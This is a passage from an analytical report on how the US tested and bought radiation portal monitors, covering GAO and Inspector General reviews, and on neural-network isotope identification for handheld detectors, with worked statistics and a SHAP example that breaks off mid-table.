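DNDO held those tests at the Nevada Test Site in February and March 2007, hoping for certification by 26 June. GAO examined the plan and results and consulted experts from four national laboratories. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2007) concluded that the tests were not objective or rigorous.

Before the formal tests, DNDO made many practice runs with almost all the materials and combinations it was going to use. It let the ASP contractors collect data from these runs and adjust their systems to identify the materials. The contractors could not prepare this way for real port cargo, so the tests probably overstated how well the systems would work at a port.

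The tests were also easier for the ASP than screening at a port would be, because they included too few of the harmless radioactive materials that can obscure a threat in real cargo. Officials from the Energy Department and its laboratories had pointed this out in November 2006 and suggested more challenging materials, but DNDO replied that it could not get them before the June deadline. DNDO also made the test harder for the ASP's rival, the handheld identifiers, than port use would be, by leaving out a standard CBP procedure that is fundamental to how well they work in the field.

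DNDO tried to fill the gaps with computer simulations. GAO and other experts considered simulations a poor substitute for tests with real nuclear material and realistic cargo. GAO wanted a DHS group not involved in the ASP purchase to run any further tests DHS needed.

GAO also objected to how DNDO reported another series of ASP tests, Phase 3, which was meant to find areas that needed improvement. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, a separate review of that series, warned that the test report did not fully disclose its limitations, particularly those of comparing systems on a small number of runs. For example, a new portal might detect a source in 17 of 20 runs and an old one in 14 of 20 (invented numbers). If the two were equally good, chance alone would put the new one at least that far ahead about 23% of the time.

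### A harder test and a quick failure

DNDO designed new tests for 2008, originally scheduled to run from April to September. Contractors took no part in conducting the tests at the Nevada Test Site. The next stage was to test whether the portals could work within a port's operations. CBP would then try them at four land crossings and two seaports, and the DHS Science and Technology Directorate would independently evaluate them at one of the seaports. Aloise credited DHS with making the tests more rigorous and the results more credible.

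The early results were mixed. ASPs had a large advantage over plastic portals in detecting certain nuclear materials when testers concealed them about as well as the Energy Department's guidance assumed. The gap narrowed when the materials were slightly less concealed, because both systems often succeeded, and when they were slightly more concealed, because both had difficulty. In secondary inspection, ASPs were better than handheld identifiers at finding a threat among naturally radioactive goods, but their advantage on shielded material again varied with the conditions.

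GAO also thought the certification standard was too low, since it required only a marginal improvement in detecting certain weapons-usable materials. Officials told GAO that the guidance behind the current detection threshold was based on what plastic panels could sense rather than on an analysis of what smugglers might do. DNDO had also not funded work to fine-tune the plastic portals' software, so ASPs were being compared with old equipment that was not performing at its best. GAO asked for a comparison with the plastic portals' full potential, and DHS refused. The retuning that began in 2014 partly supports GAO's view that the old portals could do better, although GAO was mainly concerned with their sensitivity and the published gains are reductions in nuisance alarms.

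Two vendors took part in the 2008 round. One had such severe problems fitting its system into port operations that it might have had to repeat earlier tests. The other reached CBP's field trial, which CBP suspended after two weeks because the new portals sent more vehicles to secondary inspection than the existing equipment did.

The field trial could reveal this fault but not missed threats, because testers can't hide weapon material in commercial cargo. DNDO had planned to simulate such threats in "injection studies" but decided to postpone them until after certification, even though delays elsewhere had given it more time to complete them. In 2007 GAO had opposed using simulations in place of physical tests, and in 2009 it wanted both. These positions are consistent because simulations can cover far more kinds of cargo than a test range can, and tests with real material can reveal errors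 in the simulations.

The National Academy of Sciences also reviewed the programme. Defense Daily's *Outside Reviewers See Few Positives in ASP Program* reports that the academy and GAO separately found that ASPs had brought only marginal improvements and that the cost of replacing the existing portals outweighed the benefits. The academy's review was a useful second opinion because GAO had by then criticised the programme for three years.

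DHS ran three more rounds of field tests after the 2008 tests. The Secretary, Janet Napolitano, did not certify ASPs for either use. On 26 July 2011 DNDO's director, Warren Stern, told a House subcommittee that the programme was over, and Napolitano confirmed this in a letter to the committee's chairman in October.

### The price of independent testing

Independent reviews kept DHS from buying a fleet of ASPs, each of which cost $514,000 more over its lifetime than a plastic portal and created more work for officers. The reviews also changed how DNDO worked. Its final report on the Nevada tests, dated March 2009, included a section on the tests' limitations, which GAO had called for.

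Four years passed between DNDO's first target date for certification and the cancellation. Independent testing caused only part of that delay. DNDO had turned down more realistic materials in late 2006 to save time, then had to design a new test campaign for 2008. Aloise warned that tying tests closely to a decision to buy gives officials a reason to postpone the difficult tests and say less about the results. The 2007 deadline appears to have had that effect.

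It is still fair to object that, if ASPs had been much better at finding uranium, each year of testing would have meant another year of worse protection. DHS agreed to GAO's suggestion of a phased deployment, in which CBP would have run a limited number of certified portals first and fixed any problems before buying the rest. This is a sensible compromise when the old equipment remains in place. The delay in improving the existing plastic portals may have been the greater loss. In 2009 DNDO expected small gains in sensitivity from fine-tuning them but had not yet funded the work, and CBP's revised settings did not arrive until 2014.

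### How much a clean test proves

Even a well-designed test leaves some uncertainty about missed detections. Suppose that a portal misses a proportion *p* of threat loads and that each trial is independent of the others. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without a miss is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the 95% upper bound on *p*, set this equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

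*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A portal that misses 1% of threat loads would pass 300 trials without a miss about one time in twenty. So 300 trials without a miss support the claim that the miss rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero or even as low as one in a thousand.

| Trials without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

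After a single miss, testers would need about 475 trials to support the same claim of "below 1%". Comparing two devices also takes many runs. If a handheld identifier misidentifies a material 20% of the time and an ASP does so 10% of the time, the ASP meets the requirement to halve the error. But for that one material, testers would need about 200 runs with each device to have a four-in-five chance of confirming that the ASP is better at all.

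The rule also requires independent trials. If testers drive ten different loads through a portal 30 times each, and the portal either always detects a given load or always misses it, the 29 repeats of each load add nothing. The 300 passes then amount to ten trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 26%. Even that figure assumes that the testers chose the ten loads at random from everything a smuggler might send, which nobody can do. The bound applies only to the conditions tested, including the source, the cargo around it, the vehicle's speed and the state of the detector.

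Background radiation is one of those conditions. *Metrics and Methods for Radiation Detection Algorithm Characterization for Nuclear/Radiological Source Search* (Bandstra, Britt and colleagues, 2024) gives recommendations from eight Energy Department laboratories and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory on the data developers should use to train and test detection software, including the variety of sources, shielding, detector responses and backgrounds. One example is a portal by the sea whose count rate rose and fell with the tide over four days, with rain on the second day. A test at an inland desert site would include no tides and little rain. The paper also plots how the probability of detection changes with the strength of the source and its distance from the detector. Such a curve would have made the 2008 results easier to understand by showing where ASPs had an advantage and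 how quickly it disappeared.

### The replacement programme

When DHS tried again, its main aim was to save labour. In 2016 it planned to replace 150 to 250 portals at busy ports during fiscal years 2018 to 2020. Defense Daily's *DHS Finds That Legacy RPMs, With Proper Maintenance, Can Last Until 2030* reported that DHS had found most of the old portals could keep working until at least 2030 with proactive maintenance and spare parts. But a DHS analysis indicated that enhanced portals could have a nuisance alarm rate up to 99% lower. According to GAO, officials expected this to be low enough for CBP to monitor all of a port's lanes from one room and move officers to other work.

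PNNL (2022) said that a command centre for the port of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which has 11 terminals and 79 portal lanes, could reduce the officers needed for radiation scanning from more than 60 to six. Each of the six would be responsible for about 13 lanes. If every lane had one nuisance alarm an hour (an invented rate), each officer would face a new alarm every four or five minutes. With 99% fewer alarms, each officer would face about one per eight-hour shift. PNNL presented remote operation as a capability for portals generally, so CBP may not need the replacement portals to get some of this benefit.

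L3 Technologies, Leidos and Smiths Detection won contracts worth up to $291.4 million in total. Defense Daily reported that DHS was initially buying three systems from each company. Tests between December 2019 and February 2020 found deficiencies that required more than 100 corrective actions. That February, CBP and CWMD signed a requirements document for the new portals. According to CBP, the document permitted a nuisance alarm rate nearly double that of the existing fleet.

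CWMD said that the portals met this requirement in October 2021. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Radiation Portal Monitors From Smiths Detection* (2021) reported that a month later CWMD had ordered 110 of them from Smiths Detection for land crossings, with installation due between December 2021 and May 2023. But the requirement no longer measured what the programme was meant to achieve. CBP officials told GAO that the new portals had produced more nuisance alarms in recent tests than the old ones, and that putting them into service in that state would be unacceptable.

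For every 100 nuisance alarms from the old portals, the 2016 analysis implied that new ones might raise as few as one, while the 2020 requirement allowed almost 200. Part of this gap may come from retuning the old portals, which cut seaport alarms by 78%. In this example, alarms would fall from 100 to 22, and double the later rate would be 44. GAO doesn't give the baseline for the 2016 analysis. If the analysis used the original settings, the new portals could raise fewer nuisance alarms than the 2014 fleet but still more than the fleet they were replacing. This can easily happen when an agency buys slowly while its old equipment improves, and GAO had raised a version of the problem with DNDO in 2009.

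CBP estimated that the higher rate would add 30 to 40 minutes of secondary inspection per portal each day. PNNL's retuning figures imply roughly 15 minutes per alarm, so this would mean two or three more alarms per portal each day. Across the 216 portals that CWMD intended to install, the extra inspections would take between 39,000 and 53,000 hours a year. Retuning had saved about 57,000 hours a year, so the new portals could have offset most of that saving.

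### The dispute over the cause

CBP officials blamed the list of threats that the new portals had to detect, some of which they considered improbable. Testing for these improbable threats required special software, whereas testers could have used readily available samples for other threats. The software was so complex that it contained errors, and correcting them added to the delay. The officials also believed that having to detect the improbable threats had raised the nuisance alarm rate.

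CWMD officials denied that the threat requirements had caused delays. They said the technical basis for the requirements had been in place since 2015 and that CBP had approved the requirements document in 2020. They also pointed to a government shutdown and a vendor's protest over a contract.

CBP's explanation for the alarms is plausible. In the model from the discussion of tenfold cuts, software that separates harmless loads from threats by *d* = 4.16 can detect 95% of threats with about 6,000 nuisance alarms per million vehicles. If it must also detect 95% of a second kind of threat that is harder to separate, with *d* = 3.50, the threshold has to fall from 2.51 to about 1.86. Nuisance alarms then rise about fivefold, to about 32,000 per million vehicles, even if nobody ever tries to smuggle the second threat.

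However, the dates weaken CBP's argument. If the technical grounds for the requirements existed in 2015, DHS should have taken them into account in the analysis behind the 99% figure a year later. The analysts may have left them out. CWMD's defence is also incomplete, because the denial GAO reports is about the delays and doesn't directly address the alarm rate. CBP accepted the requirement by signing it, but that doesn't show that the requirement was wise.

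The two agencies could have settled much of this by running the new software twice on the same recorded traffic, once with the full list of threats and once without those CBP thought improbable, and counting the alarms. The difference would have shown how much more officer time it takes to screen for those threats. Deciding whether a threat is too improbable to justify that time also requires intelligence about smugglers, as well as physics.

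### The outcome by 2026

In February 2022 CWMD expected the new portals to be fully in service by early 2024, more than three years later than planned in 2016. It estimated the programme's lifetime cost at $255 million to $293 million. GAO recommended that CWMD work with CBP to reconsider what it was buying.

CWMD responded by giving up the programme's second phase, which was to develop a modular portal with an open design, so that several suppliers could replace or upgrade its parts. CBP had feared that developing this would be more complicated than the first phase. HSToday's *DHS CWMD Suspends Radiation Portal Technology Enhancement and Replacement (RAPTER) Program* carried the notice to companies that work had stopped. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented, noting that CWMD was still buying portals under the first phase.

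The first phase has outlasted CWMD. According to CT Strategies, the 2027 budget request covered a limited number of portals for CBP's sites and the installation of others that DHS had already bought for rail crossings. It is unclear how many of the planned 216 portals are in service or how often they alarm in the field. ERNIE may have improved them since 2022, but without a field alarm rate, the public can't tell whether the new portals save CBP any work, let alone approach the 99% cut.

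The ASP programme had a clear end because Congress had required the Secretary to make a specific finding comparing the new portals with the equipment already in use. For the later replacement portals, CBP and CWMD agreed on a target that the existing fleet already beat, so passing the test could not show whether they were worth buying.

### Oversight after purchase

A successful test shows only how a portal performed at the time. DHS guidance requires agencies to keep monitoring equipment in service, correct its faults and periodically review whether it still meets their needs. A hotline complaint led the DHS Office of Inspector General to investigate whether this was being done for the plastic portals, and its 2022 audit concluded that it was not.

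The simplest failure was that some ports' procedures omitted operational checks. Some of those procedures also did not cover what officers should do when a portal was out of action or whom to call for repairs.

An operational check can catch a panel that has stopped working, but one that is slowly losing sensitivity may still respond to a test source, so CBP also needs to assess panels periodically. After assessing 271 panels in 2017 and many more in 2018, CBP replaced the urgent cases and some panels with milder signs of wear. It then stopped the assessments, so by 2022 it did not know whether the remaining worn panels had deteriorated further.

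CBP and CWMD managed the portals jointly. A 2018 plan called for an annual assessment of the panels, but CBP did not keep this up, and the two agencies had no agreed oversight activities until CWMD revised the plan in February 2021. Meanwhile, between fiscal years 2018 and 2020, CWMD spent about $68 million on moving, retiring and improving portals, and CBP spent about $43 million on maintenance.

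DHS accepted both recommendations but complained that the auditors had ignored good work, including research since 2017 on enclosed plastic panels to replace those that degrade. The auditors replied that they had taken the new panels into account. The auditors had the stronger argument, because better panels are of limited use to an agency that doesn't know which old ones to replace.

Divided responsibility for the portals was an old problem. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2013) found that DNDO and CBP did not accurately track their portals and that CBP did not always move them promptly when conditions at seaports changed. It recommended that they choose a single office to coordinate the programme. Nine years later, its auditors were asking CBP and CWMD, which had taken DNDO's place, to agree on a support plan that would include panel assessments and regular performance analysis. DHS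 promised the plan by June 2022, but the Inspector General's office still listed that recommendation as open in February 2026.

With CWMD gone, CBP can no longer blame another agency for such lapses, but no other agency has a direct stake in how the portals perform. The explanatory statement that the Senate Appropriations Committee published for the 2026 homeland security bill partly addresses this. It directs CBP to plan for independent verification of each major acquisition programme and, every quarter, either report the findings to Congress or explain why no one has done the work.

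## Neural networks inside portable detectors

In 2022 the Nevada National Security Site, the desert range where DNDO had tested the ASP, funded a one-year project to put neural networks inside small detectors and so reduce the reliance on human experts. *Deploying Isotope Identification Machine Learning Models*, by Dean, Guise and colleagues, explains that agencies may deploy hundreds or thousands of detectors after a major disaster, or at an event such as the Super Bowl or a presidential inauguration. Each detector sends its spectra by radio, through a controller and a phone application or relay, to an expert who reviews them. As agencies add detectors, the same number of experts have more spectra to review and become overloaded. Terabytes of data also congest the communication links, and beyond a certain point extra detectors provide no new information.

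The shortage of experts is a common reason to automate. *The Evaluation of Machine Learning Techniques for Isotope Identification* (Fjeldsted, Morrow and colleagues, 2024) notes that analyzing any large stream of spectra with the traditional tools takes many trained spectroscopists.

The Nevada team planned two kinds of network, one to identify isotopes and one to flag readings that needed a person's attention. The second would have reduced the experts' workload even if the first had failed. The team built its first networks on ordinary computers, intending to move them to detectors later. It trained them on real spectra from its laboratory's database and simulated spectra from GADRAS, a Sandia program that calculates how a given detector responds to a given source. The data covered six isotopes, none of them weapon material: caesium-137 and cobalt-60, which are used in industry, and iodine-131,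 technetium-99m, thallium-201 and fluorine-18, which are used in hospitals.

Even on this short list the identifications were inaccurate, and no network ever ran on a detector. Dean and colleagues called the results "disappointing" and attributed them to a small training set and their own mistakes in choosing settings such as the number and size of layers. They also described their lead investigator as inexpert. The project therefore provides little evidence about whether a network can do the job.

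Neural networks can now fit inside a handheld detector and run on very little power. The shortage of good training data has proved harder to fix.

### How a small network names an isotope

Handheld identifiers already match peaks or whole spectra against a library. *Radioisotope Identification with List-Mode Gamma-Ray Data* (Patel, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) points out that even advanced programs such as GADRAS typically lose accuracy when the distance, shielding or background differs from what the library assumes. An imperfect neural network could therefore still improve on these programs.

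Mirion, a manufacturer of radiation detectors, is developing a neural network called 3NID (Neural Network for Nuclide Identification) for its backpack and handheld instruments. According to an early Mirion poster, the input is a spectrum of 1,024 channels, or energy bins. The instrument can use the raw spectrum or subtract a background measurement first, and Mirion trained a separate network for each option.

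The first layer slides a set of short filters along the spectrum. A filter is a list of weights. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the counts beneath them and adds the results. With three weights, the output at channel *i* is

*y*ᵢ = *w*₁*x*ᵢ₋₁ + *w*₂*x*ᵢ + *w*₃*x*ᵢ₊₁

A hypothetical filter with weights −1, 2 and −1 gives −10 + 20 − 10 = 0 on a flat stretch with 10 counts in every channel. It also gives 0 on a steady slope of 10, 20 and 30 counts, but it gives 60 on a peak of 10, 40 and 10. The filter therefore ignores a smooth background and responds to a peak. Training sets the weights, so developers don't have to specify in advance which shapes matter.

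Next, a pooling step keeps the larger of each neighbouring pair of values, which halves the length of the list. A peak that has moved by one channel will often produce the same value after pooling, so the network tolerates small calibration errors. A second layer of filters combines the outputs of the first and can respond to broader patterns, such as two peaks close together. After another pooling step, a dense layer combines evidence from the whole spectrum by letting every value influence every result.

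The output layer then calculates a separate probability for each isotope in the library. The standard formula is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where *z* is the weighted evidence for that isotope. A *z* of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a *z* of −3 gives 0.05. The probabilities need not add up to one, so two isotopes can both score highly when both are present, and all of them can score low. The instrument displays every isotope above an adjustable threshold, usually 0.5, with its confidence.

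Samie's *3NID*, a later poster from the company, reports that the embedded version takes up 304 kB and averages 65 milliseconds per run on a low-power microcontroller. At four bytes per weight, 304 kB holds about 76,000 weights. These are the maker's own figures, but they are believable because others have managed with less. *OR22-Neuromorphic Rad Detector-PD3Ra Final Report* (Ghawaly, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes an Oak Ridge prototype whose computing parts typically drew 6 milliwatts of the detector's total 291.

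### What Mirion has tested

Mirion trained 3NID entirely on simulated spectra. The early version started from 480 simulations of the backpack in front of an acrylic block that represented the wearer's body. By 2026 the company had run nearly 20,000 simulations and turned them into almost five million spectra, about 250 per simulation, by adding noise, shifting the energy scale, changing the background and mixing isotopes. These variations train the network to handle noise and drift, but any error in how a simulation models the source carries over to every spectrum made from it.

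In 2022 the company tested 3NID with measured sources, including weapon materials, at PNNL and another laboratory. Staff recorded long, clean spectra under ideal conditions, then used a computer to cut them down to a few seconds, shift them and combine them. On these altered spectra, 3NID generally needed less radiation than a conventional algorithm to identify an isotope 50% or 90% of the time. It also gave fewer false identifications, particularly with medical isotopes. The comparison is useful, but only the source signals were real, and a field measurement may also be affected by scatter from a wall or by a detector crystal heated by the sun.

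Samie describes a further campaign, still under way in 2026, that uses stationary and moving sources in more realistic conditions. The materials include industrial sources, medical isotopes and depleted uranium. The product is still in development, and Mirion's promise of fewer false positives and less "unnecessary escalation" will remain a manufacturer's claim until the company finishes the work and someone outside it repeats the comparison.

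### A detector that passed in simulation

The Oak Ridge prototype shows why the physical tests matter. Its network only raised an alarm, without identifying isotopes, and its designers meant it to turn on equipment that used more power. They trained it on simulated passes by a modelled source on part of the Oak Ridge campus, and it beat two reference methods on new simulated data.

In February 2024 the team tested the network on a track that carried real sources past the detector, ten times for each combination of speed and distance. The network did well on americium, caesium and cobalt but poorly on highly enriched uranium, weapons-grade plutonium and europium-152.

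To find out why, the team put the measured sources into simulated backgrounds, then the simulated sources into measured backgrounds.

| Source signal | Background | Three industrial sources | Plutonium | Highly enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Simulated | Good | Good | Good |
| Measured | Measured | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Measured | Simulated | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Simulated | Measured | Good | Good | Poor |

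For plutonium, performance depended on whether the source signal was real or simulated, so the simulated plutonium must have differed from the real thing in some way that affected the network. For uranium, the network did well only when both the source signal and the background were simulated. Ghawaly and colleagues could not explain this result, but they found that the simulated background contained too much low-energy scatter and that the real detector's minimum recorded energy differed from the simulation's.

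The team did not investigate the europium failure, since it had no long measurement of that source. But europium was not among the simulated training sources, which may be enough to explain the failure.

This was a research prototype, and its developers published the failure themselves. If they had run only the simulated test, they would have had good evidence that the detector worked, even though it missed the two materials it most needed to find.

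### Other things that change in the field

Temperature affects how much light a crystal gives off and how strongly the electronics amplify it, so the peaks move. If the gain rises by 3%, the caesium peak at 662 keV (kiloelectronvolts, the usual unit of gamma-ray energy) appears at 682 keV. In a 1,024-channel spectrum that runs up to 3,000 keV, this is a shift of about seven channels, which is too large for two pooling steps to absorb. Patel and colleagues recorded some of their sources for about three hours without correcting for drift, then used only the first 20 minutes. *A Virtual Frisch-Grid Geometry-Based CZT Gamma Detector for In-Field Radioisotope Identification* (Maj, 2025) lists a broad temperature range and low power use among the demands that still drive the development of handheld instruments.

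A different crystal also changes the spectrum. Samie says that 3NID can handle detectors with a resolution of 2.5% to 9% at 662 keV. The caesium peak is about 17 keV wide in the best of these and 60 keV wide in the worst, so a network trained on only one of these widths might not recognise the other. Some crystals are also slightly radioactive, which adds peaks that do not come from the object being measured.

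Backgrounds vary from place to place, as the earlier examples from streets and seaside portals showed. *The Effect Of Input Features On Advanced Gamma Ray Spectra Analysis* lists changes in background and isotope intensity among the variations that training may not capture.

Finally, the object may contain an isotope that was not in the training set. Older software has the same weakness. Mirion says of conventional laboratory analysis that isotopes missing from the library "will not be found". But a peak-matching program may leave an unexplained peak for someone to notice. Many classifiers produce probabilities that must add up to one, so if "unknown" is not an option, they assign all the probability to isotopes that are not there. 3NID's probabilities are independent and can all stay low, which is better, although the training does not guarantee that they will.

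### Adapting a model to real spectra

The obvious remedy is to train on real spectra, but someone has to collect them and label each with the correct isotope. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen, 2026) examines how much a developer can gain from unlabelled real spectra. A port or police force could gather these just by saving what its detectors record.

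The three PNNL researchers distinguish several ways field data can differ from training data. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of spectra changes but each spectrum still indicates the same isotope, as when more field sources are shielded. Under *prior shift*, isotopes turn up in different proportions. Developers often train on equal numbers of examples of each isotope, whereas detectors at a port pick up natural potassium all day. Under *concept shift*, the same isotope produces a different spectrum because the detector, geometry or background has changed. Unlabelled data help least with concept shift.

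For training, the team simulated 1.4 million spectra for each of two handheld detectors, one with a sodium iodide crystal and one with lanthanum bromide, which produces sharper peaks. Each simulated spectrum contained one of 32 isotopes. The real data consisted of 10,440 measurements with the first detector and 15,091 with the second, some taken through steel, lead or polyethylene. The researchers trained on real spectra without their labels and kept the labels for a separate test set.

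A network of this kind has two parts. One turns a spectrum into a list of features, and the other turns the features into an isotope. The best-performing methods adjusted the first part until simulated and real spectra produced similar features. One of them minimises

classification error on simulated spectra + λ × mismatch between simulated and real features

where λ sets how much the mismatch matters. In the simplest version, the mismatch is the squared difference between the average features. If one feature averages 0.8 on simulated spectra and 0.5 on real ones, it adds 0.09 to the penalty. The version the team used also compares the shapes of the two distributions. Another method trains a second network to tell simulated features from real ones, while training the first to produce features that defeat it.

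The first method raised one network's accuracy from 75.4% to 90.4% on real lanthanum bromide spectra and from 74.9% to 90.5% on sodium iodide spectra. A third method raised the accuracy of a convolutional network, the general type that Mirion uses, from 80.0% to 93.7% on lanthanum bromide. However, one of the methods reduced that network's accuracy to 77.3%.

The improvement in calibration may matter more to an officer than the improvement in accuracy. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, fell from about 22 percentage points to 4 on lanthanum bromide and 6 on sodium iodide. Before adaptation, in the worst tenth of the lanthanum bromide spectra, the model rated a wrong isotope hundreds of thousands of times as likely as the right one. The detector would probably have shown an officer the wrong isotope with a confidence score near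 100%.

The unadapted model correctly identified potassium-40, one of the most common natural isotopes, only 17% of the time. An analysis of which parts of the spectrum influenced its answers suggested that it was mistaking the lanthanum bromide crystal's own X-rays for those of europium-152. After adaptation, the model relied on potassium's real peak and was correct 83% of the time.

The test behind these gains was easy because the sources were strong, each spectrum contained one isotope, and the simulations included every isotope in the real data. Networks trained directly on labelled real spectra scored 100%, so an adapted model that gets one in ten wrong is still much less accurate. On a harder task, with mixtures of up to 14 isotopes in simulated germanium spectra, the same method raised one network's score only from 0.653 to 0.667, where 1 is perfect.

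In *Enhancing radioisotope identification in gamma spectra with transfer learning*, networks trained first on simulated spectra and then on labelled examples from the intended setting did significantly better than networks trained on either kind alone, particularly with between about 100 and 100,000 labelled examples. A national laboratory could measure 100 examples in a few days, but getting access to weapon material is harder. The PNNL team could not publish its list of isotopes or its real spectra because they are sensitive, so outside researchers can't check the most relevant results.

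### Measuring how unfamiliar a spectrum is

If accuracy depends on how closely field spectra resemble the training data, users might be able to use a measure of that resemblance to judge when to distrust a result. Fjeldsted and colleagues tried to develop such a measure. They trained four types of classifier on a single set of simulated spectra. The simulation was of a handheld detector recording mixtures of three isotopes from 10 centimetres away, with no shielding and the natural background of Albuquerque. They then tested the classifiers on 12 other sets, eight simulated and four measured, with different distances, shielding and backgrounds.

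For each isotope, they compared noise-free training spectra with noisy samples, using a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. In slightly simplified form, their dissimilarity score is

*d* = (average distance to test samples − average distance to training samples) / normal scatter of the training distances

A score near zero means the test samples resemble the training data. A score of 100 means they lie further away by 100 times the normal scatter.

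Accuracy generally fell as the source moved further from the detector. The small neural network did well on data like its training set, but its average F-score dropped below 0.5 at greater distances. Two methods based on decision trees declined less. The neural network's performance on familiar data was therefore a poor guide for an agency choosing a classifier. Changing the background radiation made little difference, but this was almost inevitable with such strong sources.

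In the published reviewers' comments on the Fjeldsted and colleagues paper, one reviewer pointed out that accuracy sometimes rose with dissimilarity, and asked how large *d* could get before a user should stop trusting the answer. The study doesn't set such a limit. A limit would also be hard to apply in practice, because *d* compares spectra of a known isotope, and an officer with a suspicious box doesn't know the isotope.

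Another reviewer suggested a simpler check, in which a port would train a separate program to tell the training spectra from new ones. If the program can tell them apart, the spectra have changed. Lalor and colleagues ran a similar test on their handheld data, with scores ranging from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The test scored above 0.98 for both detectors when it used the network's features. The check doesn't show which identifications are wrong, but it requires no labels, and CBP or a police force could repeat it every month.

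### Weak sources and one false alarm an hour

Strong, stationary sources are also unlike most of what a detector measures on patrol. *Computer vision-based neural networks for radioisotope identification in urban environments* (Bachleda, Minar and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated benchmark in which a detector drives through city streets past sources that are deliberately hard to find. It stacks several consecutive spectra into an image, with energy on one axis and time on the other, and feeds the image to neural networks of the kind used to recognise photographs. Background made up about 98.5% of the samples in a typical set-up.

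With a limit of one false alarm an hour, the best network detected about 43 of every 100 sources and named 30 correctly. The older method of splitting a spectrum into readable components, which Berkeley used in the contest described earlier, detected 42 and named 26. The older method was better under stricter limits on false alarms. The training and test data came from the same simulator, so both methods could do worse on a real street.

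The false-alarm limit raises the Nevada team's problem again. According to Ghawaly and colleagues, US standards for handheld and backpack detectors allow one false alarm an hour. One officer can tolerate that, but at that rate a thousand detectors at a stadium would produce a thousand false alarms an hour, or about 17 a minute. Large deployments therefore need the stricter limits, under which the neural networks did not yet beat the older method. Networks can still help sort alarms, but this benchmark gives little support for using a network as the only source of alarms in a large deployment.

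### Detectors trained only on background

An anomaly detector needs no threat examples for training. *Low cost, mobile radiation anomaly detection with deep adversarial auto encoders* (Sayre, Bjorndahl and colleagues, 2026) describes one built around a cheap caesium iodide crystal and a small computer. Its network, an autoencoder, compresses each five-second spectrum into a few numbers and then rebuilds the spectrum from them. The network is trained only on background, so it rebuilds background well but spectra with unfamiliar peaks poorly. The size of the error is the alarm score. This version also uses a second network to push the compressed numbers towards a bell curve, which keeps ordinary backgrounds close together.

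The team tested the method on the simulated city data and on small laboratory sources. At an event in Texas run with DHS, they also took the detector into the field, by hand and on a drone, with caesium, uranium and plutonium sources. They report that the method worked on sources and in places that were not in its training data.

This is an advantage when the source is an isotope that nobody thought to simulate. The Oak Ridge network lacked it because, although the network only raised alarms, its designers had trained it on examples of sources. But an autoencoder can't identify what it has found. Radiation from a hospital patient and from a piece of plutonium both differ from the background, and patients are far more common. Sayre and colleagues present their detector as a screening tool that shows there is something to investigate. Used alone, it would create more work for specialists, who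 would have to explain every alarm.

The two approaches are more useful together. The anomaly detector can flag something unusual, and the classifier can try to identify it. If the classifier recognises a common medical isotope and the rest of the spectrum looks ordinary, the officer has a likely explanation. If the anomaly score is high and no isotope fits, it is reasonable for the instrument to display "unknown", whereas a classifier alone might show the nearest wrong isotope or nothing.

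### What an untrained user needs on the screen

An officer needs to distinguish at least three situations: no radiation above background, radiation that the instrument can identify, and radiation that it can't. A display that lists only isotopes above a threshold shows an empty list in both the first and third situations, so the officer can't tell them apart.

Confidence is harder to show honestly. Suppose that developers trained a network on equal numbers of threat and medical spectra, and that it reports a threat with 90% confidence. Suppose too that this figure is perfectly calibrated for the training data, so the odds are nine to one. If medical patients on the street outnumber threats by 10,000 to one, the odds become

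9 × 1/10,000 = 0.0009

or less than one in a thousand. The officer should still act, because the consequences of ignoring a real threat could be enormous. But anyone who reads "90%" as the chance that the person in front of them is carrying plutonium will treat a patient very badly. A screen that says "possible threat, medical source more likely, send for review" would be less precise and more accurate.

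The third need is a quick way to reach someone who can read the spectrum, which some instruments provide. Mirion's *SPIR-PACK* (2022), the data sheet for the backpack used in the 3NID work, lists a function that emails a picture, the user's comments and the spectrum. The spectrum is essential because a specialist who receives only the network's label has little basis for checking it. At four bytes per channel, a 1,024-channel spectrum takes up about 4 kB, so a detector that sends only its doubtful spectra would reduce the load on the overloaded links as well as on the experts.

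The number of spectra the network sends to specialists depends on where the agency sets the threshold for "unknown". If each of 1,000 detectors sent one doubtful spectrum per eight-hour shift, specialists would receive 125 an hour. With two scientists on each case, as at Triage, each spending half an hour on it, the agency would need 125 scientists working without a break. An agency that can't supply them could have less specialised analysts look first, as CBP does, or accept more of the network's answers without review. It should choose before the event and test how many sources the chosen approach would miss.

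Specialists should also send their answers back to the developers, because labelled spectra from the field are what 3NID's simulated training set lacks.

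## Whether a network's identification can be explained

A label and a confidence score don't show how a network arrived at them. PNNL's *Detecting Nuclear Threats with Artificial Reasoning* (2022) notes that people often describe machine-learning models as black boxes that leave no trail of evidence, even for correct answers. It also describes a text-analysis tool that returns supporting documents with each answer for an analyst to read. For a spectrum, the nearest equivalent is a list of the peaks that produced the answer.

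SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) lists how much each peak contributed to the network's output. It adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to each player's contribution, treating the peaks as the players and the network's output as the winnings.

### How SHAP divides an answer among the peaks

Suppose a network reports iodine-131 with a probability of 0.95 for a spectrum with peaks at 284, 364 and 637 keV. To measure how much each peak contributed, a program removes the peaks in every combination and reruns the network each time. The outputs below are invented.

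| Peaks left in the spectrum | Output for iodine-131 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| 284 | 0.10 |
| 364 | 0.45 |
| 637 | 0.10 |
| 284 and 364 | 0.60 |
| 284 and 637 | 0.15 |
| 364 and 637 | 0.80 |
| All three | 0.95 |

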